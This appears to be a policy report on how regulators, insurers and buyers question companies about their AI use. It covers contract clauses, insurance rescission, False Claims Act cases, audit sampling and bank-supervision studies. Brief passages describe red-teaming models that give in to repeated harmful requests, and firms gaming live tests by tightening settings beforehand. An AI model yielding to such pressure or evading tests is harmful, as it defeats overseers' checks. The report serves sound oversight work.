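A buyer powerful enough to demand safeguards can also demand that a vendor weaken them. In an early draft of its clause, GSA sought a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). AI developers often prohibit some legal uses. The March draft would also have overridden vendors' commercial licence terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Together, these provisions could have prevented developers from enforcing their own limits.

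GSA withdrew the broad licence in June, but the final clause still takes precedence over a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service.

Governments can also use purchasing to pursue political aims. Under the rule against ideological bias, the government, as the customer, decides which answers are ideological, so the rule may be less neutral than it sounds. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major concerns about the June draft, including the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

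GSA removed most of that language. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty, a sensible requirement for any buyer. But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some earlier commenters were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

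A vendor can decline a government contract if it dislikes the terms, so for a company with plenty of other customers, those terms are less coercive than a law. But a developer that adjusts its main model to satisfy one very large buyer may change the answers everyone else gets, without the public debate that a law would bring.

Under M-26-04, agencies can also ask whether a vendor has modified its model to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government, including foreign governments and US states. A vendor that added a safeguard because a state required it would have to disclose this if asked, and might reasonably wonder whether the answer would count against it.

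## Answering the questions and the cost of a false answer

Some companies have to answer an examiner, an insurer and a customer in the same year. Suppose a regional health insurer with 900 staff is one of them. In March, the state insurance department sends it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. In June, it renews its own professional liability policy, and the renewal form has a page on AI. In September, it receives a procurement checklist from an employer that pays its staff's medical claims itself and is looking for a company to process them.

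The examination, questionnaire and checklist all cover the claims-triage model that the insurer bought from a vendor. The model scores 500,000 claims a year. It approves 350,000 for payment without human review and sends the other 150,000 to reviewers with a suggested decision.

### The work behind the answers

A company first has to find out what AI it uses. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises insurers to "build or refresh" an inventory that records each system's data, outputs, degree of automation and supplier. It recommends covering human resources and cybersecurity as well as claims, so whoever compiles the inventory must question departments that may never have dealt with an insurance examiner. Invoices can help identify the systems in use, but they won't list free tools.

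The lawyers also suggest deciding which department is responsible for each answer, which may not be the department responsible for the system. If a company lawyer writes the answer about the triage model, the head of claims should confirm it, because the claims department knows whether reviewers read the files or just click "accept".

The table lists the records that supervisory examiners, insurers and procurement teams are likely to want. The last column is a guess about a company like this one.

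| Record | Entry for the triage model | Does it exist before anyone asks? |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | Vendor, version, purpose, data used | Partly, in contracts and invoices |
| Named owner | Head of claims | Informally |
| Risk tier | High, because it can lead to denials | Probably not |
| Test records | 2,000 claims checked each quarter | Payment errors, yes; bias, less often |
| Incident log | A March update that wrongly suggested 412 denials | Scattered through complaints and help-desk tickets |
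| Board report | One page, twice a year | Only after something serious |

Surveys support only part of this guess. The NAIC's surveys support the row on testing, since nearly a third of health insurers did not regularly test for bias. Vendors' records are harder to judge, because vendors that left performance results off their FactSheets may have had results they didn't want to publish.

### One file and three answers

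The company can keep one evidence file for the triage model, with a dated description, the version history, recent test results, the rate at which reviewers overrule the model, the incident log and the vendor's contract. The examiner may want all of it, while the underwriter will probably read a page. The employer will care most about payment errors and its staff's medical data, and shouldn't see anything about other customers' claims.

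Without a shared file, three departments may write three different answers. Compliance tells the examiner that a person reviews every denial, which is true. The finance department, which buys the company's insurance, has heard this and answers "no" when the underwriter asks whether any AI makes decisions without human review. Sales tells the employer that the company settles 70% of claims instantly with no human involvement, which is also true and is written evidence that finance's answer is false.

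If the model later approves $2 million in bogus claims that are paid with the employer's money, the employer will sue. The company will then turn to its professional liability insurer, whose lawyers will read the sales team's answers.

Answers can also conflict when nobody has made a mistake. If the vendor updates the model in July, the test results the underwriter received in June describe a version no longer in use. The company might also report 40 models to the examiner and 12 AI systems to the underwriter, and both numbers could be right. The company can avoid most of this confusion by putting a date and a definition beside each number.

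In the lawsuit *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the families of two people who had Medicare Advantage plans allege that UnitedHealthcare used a tool called nH Predict to decide how much care members could have after leaving hospital. The company calls the tool "a guide" and says that clinicians decide, according to *The Lying Machine* (Cringely, 2026).

The families also allege that the tool was wrong about nine times out of ten, based on how often the company's denials were reversed on appeal. That figure could be far too high. If an insurer denies 1,000 claims, ten patients appeal and nine win, then 90% of the appeals succeed, but only 0.9% of the denials are shown to be wrong. Nobody knows how many of the 990 denials that weren't appealed were also wrong. An insurer that had recorded how often its clinicians overruled the tool, and had rechecked a random sample of denials, would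 have much better evidence on both points.

### When an insurer cancels the policy

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, had 150 employees, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. In 2022 it applied to Travelers for cyber cover and answered that it used multi-factor authentication (MFA) for administrative or privileged access. Its chief executive and a person responsible for its network security signed the application. Cover began in April, and ransomware hit the company in May.

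After investigating, Travelers sued in July, alleging that ICS used MFA only to protect its firewall (Insurance Journal, *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use*, 2022). In August, the two sides agreed to have the court rescind the policy, which Reed Smith (2022) put at $1 million. Insurance Journal reported that they also agreed the policy would cover nobody for past, present or future claims.

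Because the parties settled, no judge decided whether ICS had lied or just misunderstood the question. Either way, ICS ended up as if it had never had the policy. Travelers said it would not have insured ICS had it known the truth, but a refusal in March would at least have given ICS a month or two to install MFA or find another insurer before the attack.

An insurer can also review a whole application after a loss. Cottage Health, a network of California hospitals, had a breach in 2013 that allegedly exposed the records of about 32,500 patients on the internet. Its insurer paid $4.125 million to settle the patients' lawsuit and more than $1 million in other costs, then sued to get the money back. Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) contrasts the hospitals' answers with what the insurer says it found.

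| Cottage answered "Yes" to | What the insurer alleged |
|---|---|
| Replacing factory default settings | Default settings had allowed anonymous access since the server's operating system was installed |
| Checking weekly for security patches and installing them within 30 days | Some software was so old that patches no longer existed |
| Reassessing its exposure to threats at least yearly | It did no regular risk assessments and reviewed its policies every three years |
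| Making vendors hold enough assets or insurance to cover a breach | The vendor involved in the breach had neither |

These are one side's allegations. The insurer's first suit, in 2015, failed because the policy required the parties to try mediation or arbitration first. After mediation failed, the insurer sued again in May 2016.

The insurer made two arguments. The first was that Cottage's answers were false when it gave them. A false answer voided the policy if it was meant to deceive or if it materially affected the insurer's decision, so an honest mistake could be enough. The second relied on an exclusion for losses arising from any failure to "continuously implement" the controls described in the application. Under a clause like that, a policyholder that answered truthfully can still lose its cover later if it doesn't maintain those controls.

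Suppose the health insurer truthfully answers in June that it tests the triage model every quarter, then misses the October test because the tester has left. If a bad update in November goes unnoticed, the company's own insurer could refuse to pay the resulting claim. The company would be safer writing that it tested the model four times in the past year, which commits it to less.

In New York, too, an insurer can rescind a policy over a misstatement that was not wilful, and whoever signs an application is bound by it. A state appeals court reaffirmed both rules in 2024, according to Barclay Damon's *NYS Appellate Court Dismisses Claim Based on Material Misrepresentations in Insurance Application* (2024).

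Saying too little can be as bad as saying something false. In September 2025 a federal judge in Illinois let the insurer Berkley rescind a policy held by Call One, a telecommunications company that had not given details of a City of Chicago audit when it renewed. Call One argued that it had never admitted wrongdoing in the audit, but the judge rejected this argument, according to Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled to Rescission of Policy Based on Material Misrepresentations* (2025). Mealey's *Federal Judge* (2025) reports that the judge also concluded that, without the rescission, Berkley would have breached its duties to defend and indemnify Call One, so the company lost cover it would have had. A company whose regulator is looking into its triage model should mention the inquiry at renewal, even if it expects to be cleared.

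In June 2026 the insurer Great American sued to rescind seven policies connected to one California landlord over a single application answer (Romero, 2026, *Great American sues to rescind seven policies tied to California landlord*). A shared evidence file carries a similar risk, because one mistake in it will reach the examiner, the underwriter and every customer. Someone who didn't write the file should check it before anyone copies from it.

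### Promises to the government

A company that gives a false answer to a US government buyer can face a case under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against knowingly submitting false claims for payment. The Justice Department has used it since 2022 against contractors that broke their promises about cybersecurity.

LOGZONE, a defence contractor in Alabama, had to score its own security on a scale from −203 to 110. In October 2021 it gave itself a perfect 110. Government assessors gave it −170 in February 2024, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) reported that LOGZONE settled for $507,144, half of it restitution, without admitting liability. The case is a warning about self-assessment in general, since nobody seems to have corrected the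 score for more than two years.

Company insiders have a financial reason to report false answers, because the False Claims Act lets a private citizen sue on the government's behalf and share the proceeds. In November 2026 the aerospace company ILC agreed to pay $13 million, of which its former director of cybersecurity will receive $2.35 million (Starks 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*). A former Honeywell employee will receive $375,823 from a settlement of about $2 million (Justice Department 2026, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M*). Both shares are about 18%. Whistleblowers of all kinds filed 1,297 new complaints under the Act last year, up from 980 in 2024, and some now use AI to search public data for cases (Bantz 2026, *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*).

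A buyer of a company can inherit its false answers. Ingersoll Rand learned of the problem at ILC Dover only after buying the company in June 2024, and says it had fixed the problem by October. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the acquirer of a defence contractor's cybersecurity business became liable as its successor in an $8.4 million settlement in 2025.

Lawyers expect similar cases over AI. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) names health-care tools as a likely early target, because they can influence the diagnoses and bills that the government pays for. Its closest examples of enforcement over claims about AI came under other laws. In one, the Federal Trade Commission ordered a marketer to pay $1 million for claiming that its AI could make websites comply with accessibility guidelines. O'Melveny also warns that a vendor without a government contract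 can be liable for causing someone else's false claim. The vendor of the triage model could face that risk if the health insurer uses the model for Medicare plans.

These cases would be harder to prove than a missing security control. Suppose a vendor promises an agency 95% accuracy and the model reaches 88% after an update. The promise may have been true when the vendor made it, and the vendor may not have known about the decline. Fina and Suzor (2025), in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, add that a false statement counts only if the government would have refused to pay if it had known the truth. An agency that knowingly bought an imperfect system may struggle to show that it would have refused.

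A contract that ties payment to quarterly test scores, like the one suggested for the city's chatbot, would remove much of this difficulty. The agency should also require the vendor to keep old versions of the model and records of their outputs because, as Fina and Suzor point out, the model in dispute may no longer exist in the same form by the time a case begins.

Contractors can also use AI to fabricate the evidence. In August 2026, an appeals board found that a contractor may have done this with financial documents in a payment dispute (Robles, 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*).

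### False statements to examiners

Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A banker who tells an OCC examiner that staff tested a kill switch, knowing that they didn't, risks prosecution. State insurance examiners work under state law, but a separate federal statute makes it a crime for people in the insurance business to deceive a state regulator in financial documents.

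An honest mistake does much less harm in an examination than in an insurance application. A bank can correct a factual error at the exit meeting, but a policyholder may learn of its error only after a loss.

| False answer to | Does an honest mistake count? | What the company could lose |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer | Often, if the answer was material | The whole policy, from its start |
| The US government as customer | No, but reckless disregard for the truth does | Up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties |
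| A federal examiner | Not as a crime | Its examiner's trust and, if it lied, a criminal case |
| A private customer | It depends on the contract | The contract, and possibly damages |

### Who else can read the answer

A bank can be fairly open with its examiners because the law restricts who else can see what it tells them. Courts recognise a bank examination privilege that protects supervisors' opinions and their frank exchanges with banks. The privilege belongs to the regulator, a judge can override it for good cause, and it doesn't cover plain facts. A borrower who sues over a lending model would struggle to get the examiner's criticism of it, but might get the bank's own test results. A statute also lets a bank show its supervisors a lawyer's confidential memo without losing the right to withhold it from others.

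The health insurer has to check what its state protects. Foley & Lardner's lawyers warn insurers not to assume that their answers are automatically confidential. They recommend identifying the law that applies, using any required forms, marking every document and controlling how it is sent. Some regulators in the NAIC pilot have assured companies that they won't use it as a compliance tool. Those assurances offer less protection than a statute, especially if the staff who gave them leave.

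An insurance application has no comparable protection from disclosure. Columbia Casualty reproduced Cottage's answers in a public complaint. A public-sector customer may have to release a vendor's answers under a public records law, and some publish them voluntarily.

Internal records can also end up in court. Lawyers for policyholders suggest seeking insurers' AI training data and the limits they set on its use, according to Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*. If a patient sues the health insurer, the patient's lawyer would want to find a log entry about 412 wrongly suggested denials. The company's own lawyers may therefore advise staff to write less, leave out opinions about blame, or have outside counsel run the investigation in the hope of keeping its report privileged.

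It is sensible to leave speculation out of the log, but not the incident itself. Without the entry, the next person to install an update won't know what went wrong last time, and finance can't truthfully answer an underwriter who asks about past failures. The entry could also help the company in court if it records that staff found the error in four days and paid the claims. A full log helps a company more if it fixes its mistakes, which may be why some lawyers prefer not to have one.

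### The White House proposal

Fear of penalties also discourages disclosure to the government. On 12 November 2026, officials from the White House's AI task force recommended that agencies limit regulatory liability over cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this account to an official who was not named because the meeting was private. A month earlier, the same task force had warned developers that they must report and resolve security incidents or face unspecified consequences.

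The argument for waiving penalties when companies report incidents is that penalties fall mostly on companies that report, while those that keep quiet may never be caught. The argument against is that a waiver gives companies less reason to prevent incidents. Agencies could reduce this second problem by waiving penalties only for companies that report promptly and truthfully, and keeping full penalties for hidden incidents.

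The recommendation would do little for the health insurer in the example. It concerns government agencies and AI companies' cyber incidents, so a professional liability insurer could still rescind a policy and patients could still sue.

### Who pays for the answers

The person asking a question does little of the work it creates. A buyer might spend five minutes adding a question to a checklist that takes 30 vendors an hour each to answer, and 29 of those vendors won't get the contract. Examiners and underwriters also have little reason to count the hours their questions take, so they are likely to ask for more than they would if they had to pay for that time.

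Suppose the health insurer spends 1,000 hours a year documenting its AI systems and 15 hours on each of 20 questionnaires. The total of 1,300 hours is about 0.08% of its staff's working time. The company that sells it the triage model has 20 employees and one system to document. If it spends 150 hours on documentation and the same 15 hours on each of 20 questionnaires, its total is 450 hours, or 1.25% of its staff's time, about 16 times the insurer's share.

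The vendor can raise its prices to cover the cost of answering if its competitors face the same questions. If it competes with large companies that have a department for questionnaires, it probably has to absorb the cost or stop bidding. Standard forms reduce the work, as do short forms for low-risk uses.

Small companies are also more likely to get an answer wrong, because the owner may be filling in the form and guessing what a term means. The penalties can still be large. Swiss Automation, a machining supplier that made parts for defence contractors, agreed in December 2025 to pay $421,234 for failing to protect technical drawings, according to JD Supra's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*.

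A small company that isn't sure of an answer should choose "Unknown" where the form offers it, as At-Bay's renewal form does, and write "we don't know" where it doesn't. The underwriter may follow up or charge more, but is much less likely to rescind the policy than if the company had wrongly answered "Yes".

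## Checking whether an answer is true

An examiner, insurer or buyer who receives a "yes" still has to decide how far to believe it. Trout and colleagues attribute policyholders' wrong answers to misunderstanding and misrepresentation, and *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) adds uncertainty and oversights. Penalties for false answers may deter lying, but they do little to prevent errors by a finance manager who mistakenly believes that somebody tests the company's AI.

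Suppose an insurer asks 1,000 firms whether they retest their AI after each vendor update. Of these, 600 do, and all of them say yes. Of the 400 that don't, half also say yes. The insurer receives 800 yeses, 600 of them true, so a firm that says yes has a 75% chance of actually retesting. A no is much better evidence, because all 200 noes are true.

Suppose the insurer tests the 800 firms that said yes. The test catches 90% of missing controls and wrongly fails 5% of working ones. Of the 600 firms with the control, 570 pass. Of the 200 without it, 20 pass. A firm that passes has about a 97% chance of having the control (570 out of 590). The other 210 firms fail, including 30 that have the control. The insurer should therefore let a firm challenge its result.

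The form is still useful because if the insurer skipped it and tested all 1,000 firms, it would pay for 200 more tests, and a firm that passed would have only a 93% chance of having the control.

### What each check can show

A check is more informative if firms without the control find it hard to pass. Suppose 75% of the firms that say they retest their AI really do, and 90% of those have a written policy on it. Suppose 60% of the firms that answered falsely have one too, since a lawyer can supply a template. Seeing the policy then raises the chance that a firm retests its AI from 75% to only 82%.

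The table runs from the weakest evidence about an AI system to the strongest. The costs are rough guesses.

| Check | Cost to the person asking | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Almost nothing | Which officer answers for the statement | Whether the officer knows how the system works |
| Policy document | An hour of reading | What the firm tells staff to do | Whether they do it |
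| Outside scan | Minutes | Weak security on systems that face the internet | Models, permissions and reviewers inside the firm |
| Certificate or audit report | Low, because the firm pays the auditor | Whether an outsider found the listed controls in place | How accurate the AI is, unless the standard sets a score |
| Sampled records | Days of skilled work | What the system and staff did in real cases | Rare errors and anything nobody recorded |
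| Live test | Days or weeks, often with access to the system | What the current version does under the test's conditions | What it will do after the next update |

Buyers often ask vendors for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, so it is the better one to ask for. The report can show that the vendor of a claims model limits which employees can open customers' files, but it won't normally show whether the model handles claims correctly. The buyer should also check which product the report covers and what exceptions the auditor found.

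ISO 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI. According to Trout and colleagues, it requires reliability testing but sets no minimum score and leaves organisations to define and document their own checks. A company could in principle aim for 85% accuracy, reach it, document its checks as required and earn its certificate, while a customer assumes the certificate means something closer to 99%.

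### How many records to sample

An examiner who samples records sees what happened in real cases. For the health insurer's claims-triage model, the examiner would choose some past claims and have a specialist decide them again. A small sample can easily miss errors. If 5% of the model's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 25 will contain no errors about 28% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 25 times). The examiner needs 59 claims for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If only 1% of decisions are wrong, the examiner needs 299 for the same chance.

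Knowing where to look helps more than taking a bigger sample. Suppose the model gets 41% of claims wrong for one new treatment, which accounts for a tenth of its work, and 1% of everything else. The overall error rate is 5%, but a random sample of six claims for the new treatment has a 96% chance of including an error. Complaints might point the examiner to that treatment. The insurer shouldn't choose the sample, because it has a stake in the result.

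The specialist can be wrong too. At a July meeting recorded in NAIC (2026) papers, a panellist, Liu, reminded insurance regulators that two claims examiners may decide the same claim differently. If two specialists decide each sampled claim separately, the supervisory examiner can tell the model's clear errors from cases on which reasonable people disagree.

### Testing the system while it runs

Trout and colleagues want tests of an agent's normal work, but they also want red teamers to keep trying to make it misbehave, because a model that refuses a harmful request at first may give in by the tenth attempt. They describe benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that are useful for comparing models but too general for judging how one firm uses them. They also describe chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break something, for example by feeding false data from one AI agent to another to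 see whether anything stops the error from spreading.

Some controls depend on people, so the test has to include those people. An examiner could have the health insurer slip 40 invented claims with wrong suggestions into its reviewers' queue. If the reviewers accept 35 of the suggestions, the insurer's human review catches few errors.

A firm can also prepare for a live test, for instance by tightening a chatbot's settings the day before. Unannounced tests by independent testers make that harder, but few firms will agree to them. In the British focus group that Nurse and colleagues ran, a breach response expert wanted insurers to see reports from penetration testers, who try to break into a firm's systems with its permission. Reading these reports gives an insurer some of the benefit of a live test without paying for one.

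### How cyber insurers combine forms and scans

Many cyber insurers check an applicant's form against an outside scan, in which software looks for weaknesses in the systems the firm exposes to the internet. Trout and colleagues credit scans with helping insurers cover more small and medium-sized firms, since a scan takes minutes.

The form is a better source than a scan on backups, staff training and the data a firm holds. *Can Scanning Technologies Predict Claims?*, by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, recommends scans as a complement because they show how a firm has deployed its controls in practice. If a firm writes that it installs critical updates within 30 days, and a scan finds a server with a flaw whose fix came out 90 days ago, the underwriter can ask the firm about that server.

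Some firms can also show insurers how their own systems are configured. Mauro and Grossman (2025) report in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance* that Google Cloud customers can use a tool to compare their settings with an industry benchmark and send the resulting report to partner insurers. The insurer Coalition, which includes continuous monitoring in its policies, funded their work.

Scans can make a firm look more or less secure than it is. A firm that sets up a decoy system to attract attackers may look careless, and a firm that has handed its data to a careless supplier may look secure. A presentation from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2022) showed that scanning companies gave the same firms inconsistent scores. According to Insurance-Canada.ca (2023), some scan data are rarely updated. Talesh and Cunningham interviewed 60 people involved in cyber insurance for *The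 Technologization of Insurance* (2021) and concluded that insurers' new technology was largely symbolic and did little to improve customers' security.

Research on claims has since been more favorable to scans. Gallagher Re combined scan data with past claims and found that some of the data predicted claims. The scans were particularly good at identifying the top 20% of risks, according to Insurance Business' *Can scanning tech predict cyber claims?*. Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) examines what scans add to the simple rule that larger firms are larger risks. It estimates that scans and basic company data together could cut loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, by up to 16.4%, according to ProgramBusiness' *Cybersecurity Gaps Could Be Costing Businesses More in Insurance Claims*. This is a best-case estimate from a company that sells tools built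 on the research.

No one seems to have published a count of how often a firm's answers match its scan. In a presentation to state regulators, Sezaneh Seymour of Coalition and the researcher Daniel Woods listed seven studies by insurers, brokers and scanning companies, according to papers from the NAIC (2024). Five used scans, one used questionnaires and one used both. All seven compared these sources with claims or security incidents, so they don't show whether the sources agree with each other. The sources come closest to agreeing on software updates, since several of the scan-based studies and the questionnaire-based one linked prompt updating to fewer claims.

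Scans will be less useful for AI. An outsider can find a chatbot on a firm's website and question it, but can't see the triage model, the data it uses or whether anyone checks its suggestions. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers work with AI model suppliers, much as cyber insurers already do with cloud companies. A supplier could tell the insurer how heavily a customer uses its model, but not whether the customer's staff read the output.

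### AM Best's evidence that a control works

According to the NAIC's minutes, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told state regulators in August 2026 that two companies can have the same AI policy but very different governance in practice. In Imsirovic's view, an outsider can judge whether an insurer controls its AI by looking at what happened when something went wrong.

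If monitoring found a problem in a pricing model, for example, Imsirovic would look for a changed threshold, a limit on the model's use or extra human review. A dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence. An insurer should also be able to describe a case in which a person challenged an AI result, changed it or stopped the process, and to show that it retested the system after a vendor updated the model. For AI agents, Imsirovic wanted tested permissions, logs detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's actions, and a kill switch that returns the process to a safe state.

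At the July meeting, Colorado regulator Jason Lapham suggested that another useful event would be an insurer's decision not to use a model, or not to use it for a particular purpose, along with the reasons.

A firm can't easily produce this kind of evidence from a template, because a real event leaves dates, log entries and people who remember it. But one good example proves little, because even if the health insurer's reviewers changed only one of 150,000 suggestions last year, the insurer could still describe that change in detail. The examiner should also ask how often reviewers change suggestions and how much time they have. Five reviewers who each work 250 eight-hour days a year would have four minutes per claim, and twenty reviewers would have 16 minutes. The examiner can calculate this from the payroll without knowing anything about AI.

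Commissioner Ommen of Iowa asked whether insurers were putting such procedures in writing. Imsirovic replied that most of the information came up in conversation, and that the most consistent answer to questions about governance was that a human is in the loop. The presentation was for discussion and did not change how AM Best rates insurers, so insurers don't yet need this evidence for a rating.

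### Why a true answer goes out of date

A vendor's update can make an answer about AI false and, according to AM Best's slides, may not trigger the insurer's own review. If a vendor updates a model every month, each update has a 3% chance of breaking a control, and nobody notices, the control has a 69% chance of still working after a year. A firm that passed the insurer's test in June with a 97% chance of having the control would have a 67% chance the next June, below the 75% for an unchecked yes.

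Firms also give AI systems new permissions. Imsirovic cited research by the UK AI Security Institute, working with the Bank of England, on more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for AI agents. Over 16 months, tools that change something in an outside system, rather than only looking things up, grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%. In one year, the number of servers that could make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200. These figures cover what developers built and used, not how many insurers gave agents such powers. Still, an agent that could only read invoices in January may be able to pay them by June, while the firm's AI inventory lists it under the same name.

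A model's performance also depends on how much computing a firm buys. When the institute tested advanced models on simulated cyberattacks with many steps, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by 59% with no retraining. A form that records only the model's name and version would miss this change. Extra computing probably matters less for a model that summarises claims than for one that can keep trying different attacks, so an underwriter would have most reason to ask about token budgets when a firm uses agents on long, open-ended tasks.

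Renewal forms can also miss improvements. Mauro and Grossman describe the chief executive of a small business who told a US Senate subcommittee in 2015 about renewing its cyber policy. The firm had adopted the US government's cybersecurity framework during the year, but the short form had no place to report this. Its revenue had grown, and its premium rose by 12%.

Making the firm report certain changes when they happen takes less work than retesting regularly. Examples are a new model version, a new permission to spend or delete, or a tenfold increase in computing. To report these changes, the firm must notice them itself, which is a useful control in its own right.

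### Writing a question that someone can check

Trout and colleagues compare asking whether a car has brakes with asking whether it can stop within a given distance under normal conditions. For an AI agent, the weak question is whether it has any safeguards against attacks that trick it into breaking its rules. A better question is how many such attacks succeed in a standard set of tests.

Even a precise question can be too easy for a firm to satisfy. An examiner can check the date of a model's last test, which the NAIC's supplement includes, but the date doesn't show whether the test was useful. The examiner also needs the insurer's account of how it tested the model.

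Here is a bad question that would fit on almost any form:

> Does the company maintain appropriate human oversight of its AI systems?

The health insurer could answer "yes" in good faith whether its reviewers spend four minutes or 16 on each claim. The word "appropriate" lets the company grade itself, and "AI systems" lets it think of whichever system it supervises best. An examiner could replace it with this:

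> Between 1 July and 30 September, how many claims did the triage model suggest denying, and how many of those suggestions did reviewers change? Give the model's version, the date of any update, and the number of reviewers. Attach the log. We will choose 59 claims from it.

The new question names one system and one period, so two people at the company should give the same answer. If reviewers changed 3% of suggestions before an August update and 0.5% after it, the 59 claims should help the examiner tell whether the model improved or the reviewers stopped paying attention. The company could inflate the figure by telling reviewers to change a few harmless suggestions every week, but the examiner could probably spot that in the log.

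The better question takes longer to answer, so it makes sense to ask it only about systems that can do serious harm. A company that has never recorded its reviewers' changes can't answer it, and will have to say so or start keeping a log before the next examination.

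## Whether examinations change what banks do

An insurer that starts keeping a log because an examiner will ask for it has changed what it does. It is hard to show how often this happens, because supervisors spend the most time on firms that are already in trouble. Suppose examiners visit weak banks twice a year and strong banks once. The strong banks lose 1% of their loans, and the weak banks lose 3% but would have lost 4% with a single visit. The banks examined more often then have three times the loss rate, even though the second visit cut their losses by a quarter.

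Economists get around this problem by finding banks that received more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their health. The studies described here measure loan losses, profits and failures, and none covers examinations of AI.

### Supervision that varied by accident

US law lets small, healthy banks go 18 months between examinations instead of 12. The size limit was $250 million in assets from the mid-1990s and later rose to $500 million, so nearly identical banks on either side of it could have quite different examination schedules. Rezende and Wu (2013) found in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* that crossing the limit shortened the gap between examinations by about 98 days.

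A simple comparison of banks by how often examiners came showed almost no relationship with loan losses. A comparison using only the differences in examination frequency created by the size limit showed that 100 fewer days between examinations cut the share of loans in arrears or default by 0.64 percentage points. It also raised the return on shareholders' equity by 1.68 points, from an average of about 12%.

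The average share of bad loans was about 1%, so the estimate implies that visiting a bank three months sooner removes more than half of them. An effect that large is hard to believe, but its direction is more credible. The sample contains only well-rated, well-capitalised banks, and Emmons (2012), discussing an earlier draft, pointed out that the study offers no general evidence about large US banks. It is still relevant to the new rule that extends the 18-month cycle to more banks.

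Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied larger banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies through twelve districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. In 2014 the largest company had $2.6 trillion in assets in the New York district and $26 billion in the St Louis district. A $20 billion bank could therefore be one of the most important in St Louis but minor in New York.

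The 2019 version of the paper used supervisors' time records to show that the top banks in a district received more than twice the hours of supervision that their size, complexity and condition would predict. Compared with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, the top-ranked banks had 15–25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and their earnings were less volatile, especially in downturns. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

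Matching excluded the very largest banks because they have no equivalents elsewhere. The researchers also could not fully rule out that a bank that dominates its region is careful because it has more to lose, and they could not see what supervisors did with the extra hours. They suggest that supervisors strengthen a bank's risk managers in arguments with colleagues who want quick profits, that requests for data lead banks to build better systems, and that supervisors pass on good practices from other banks. All three could plausibly happen with AI.

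### When the supervisors left

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies a case in which supervision nearly disappeared. In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations (S&Ls, which mostly made home loans) in Texas, Arkansas and three neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, officially for better transport. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 S&Ls between them.

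Examinations fell by 28%, and many of the remaining ones lasted only part of a day. According to the paper's 2018 draft, by the end of 1985 the share of risky property investments in the S&Ls' assets had risen by over 7 percentage points compared with S&Ls elsewhere. Similar commercial banks in the same area, which had different supervisors, showed no such change, so the region's oil boom is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers attribute about 24 extra failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the government's insurance fund.

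Meanwhile, the S&Ls' reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of assets compared with other S&Ls. But they were making more use of accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses, and without these their capital fell by about one percentage point. Someone who read only the reports would have thought the S&Ls were getting safer.

In early 1986 other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive inspections. The growth in risky lending stopped, although the visitors had no prior knowledge of the firms. That is encouraging for agencies that must examine unfamiliar AI systems. But the episode began with an almost total loss of supervision at thinly capitalised firms that had only recently been allowed to make risky investments. It shows that some supervision matters, but it is much weaker evidence on whether adding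 AI questions to an ordinary examination would make a difference.

### Correcting the books and closing banks

Examinations also make banks' own reports more accurate. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) used confidential records of US examinations from 2000 to 2023 in *Supervising Failing Banks*. They found that right after an examination, banks were much more likely to correct financial statements they had already filed. At failing banks, these corrections could explain up to half of the decline in capital in the five years before failure.

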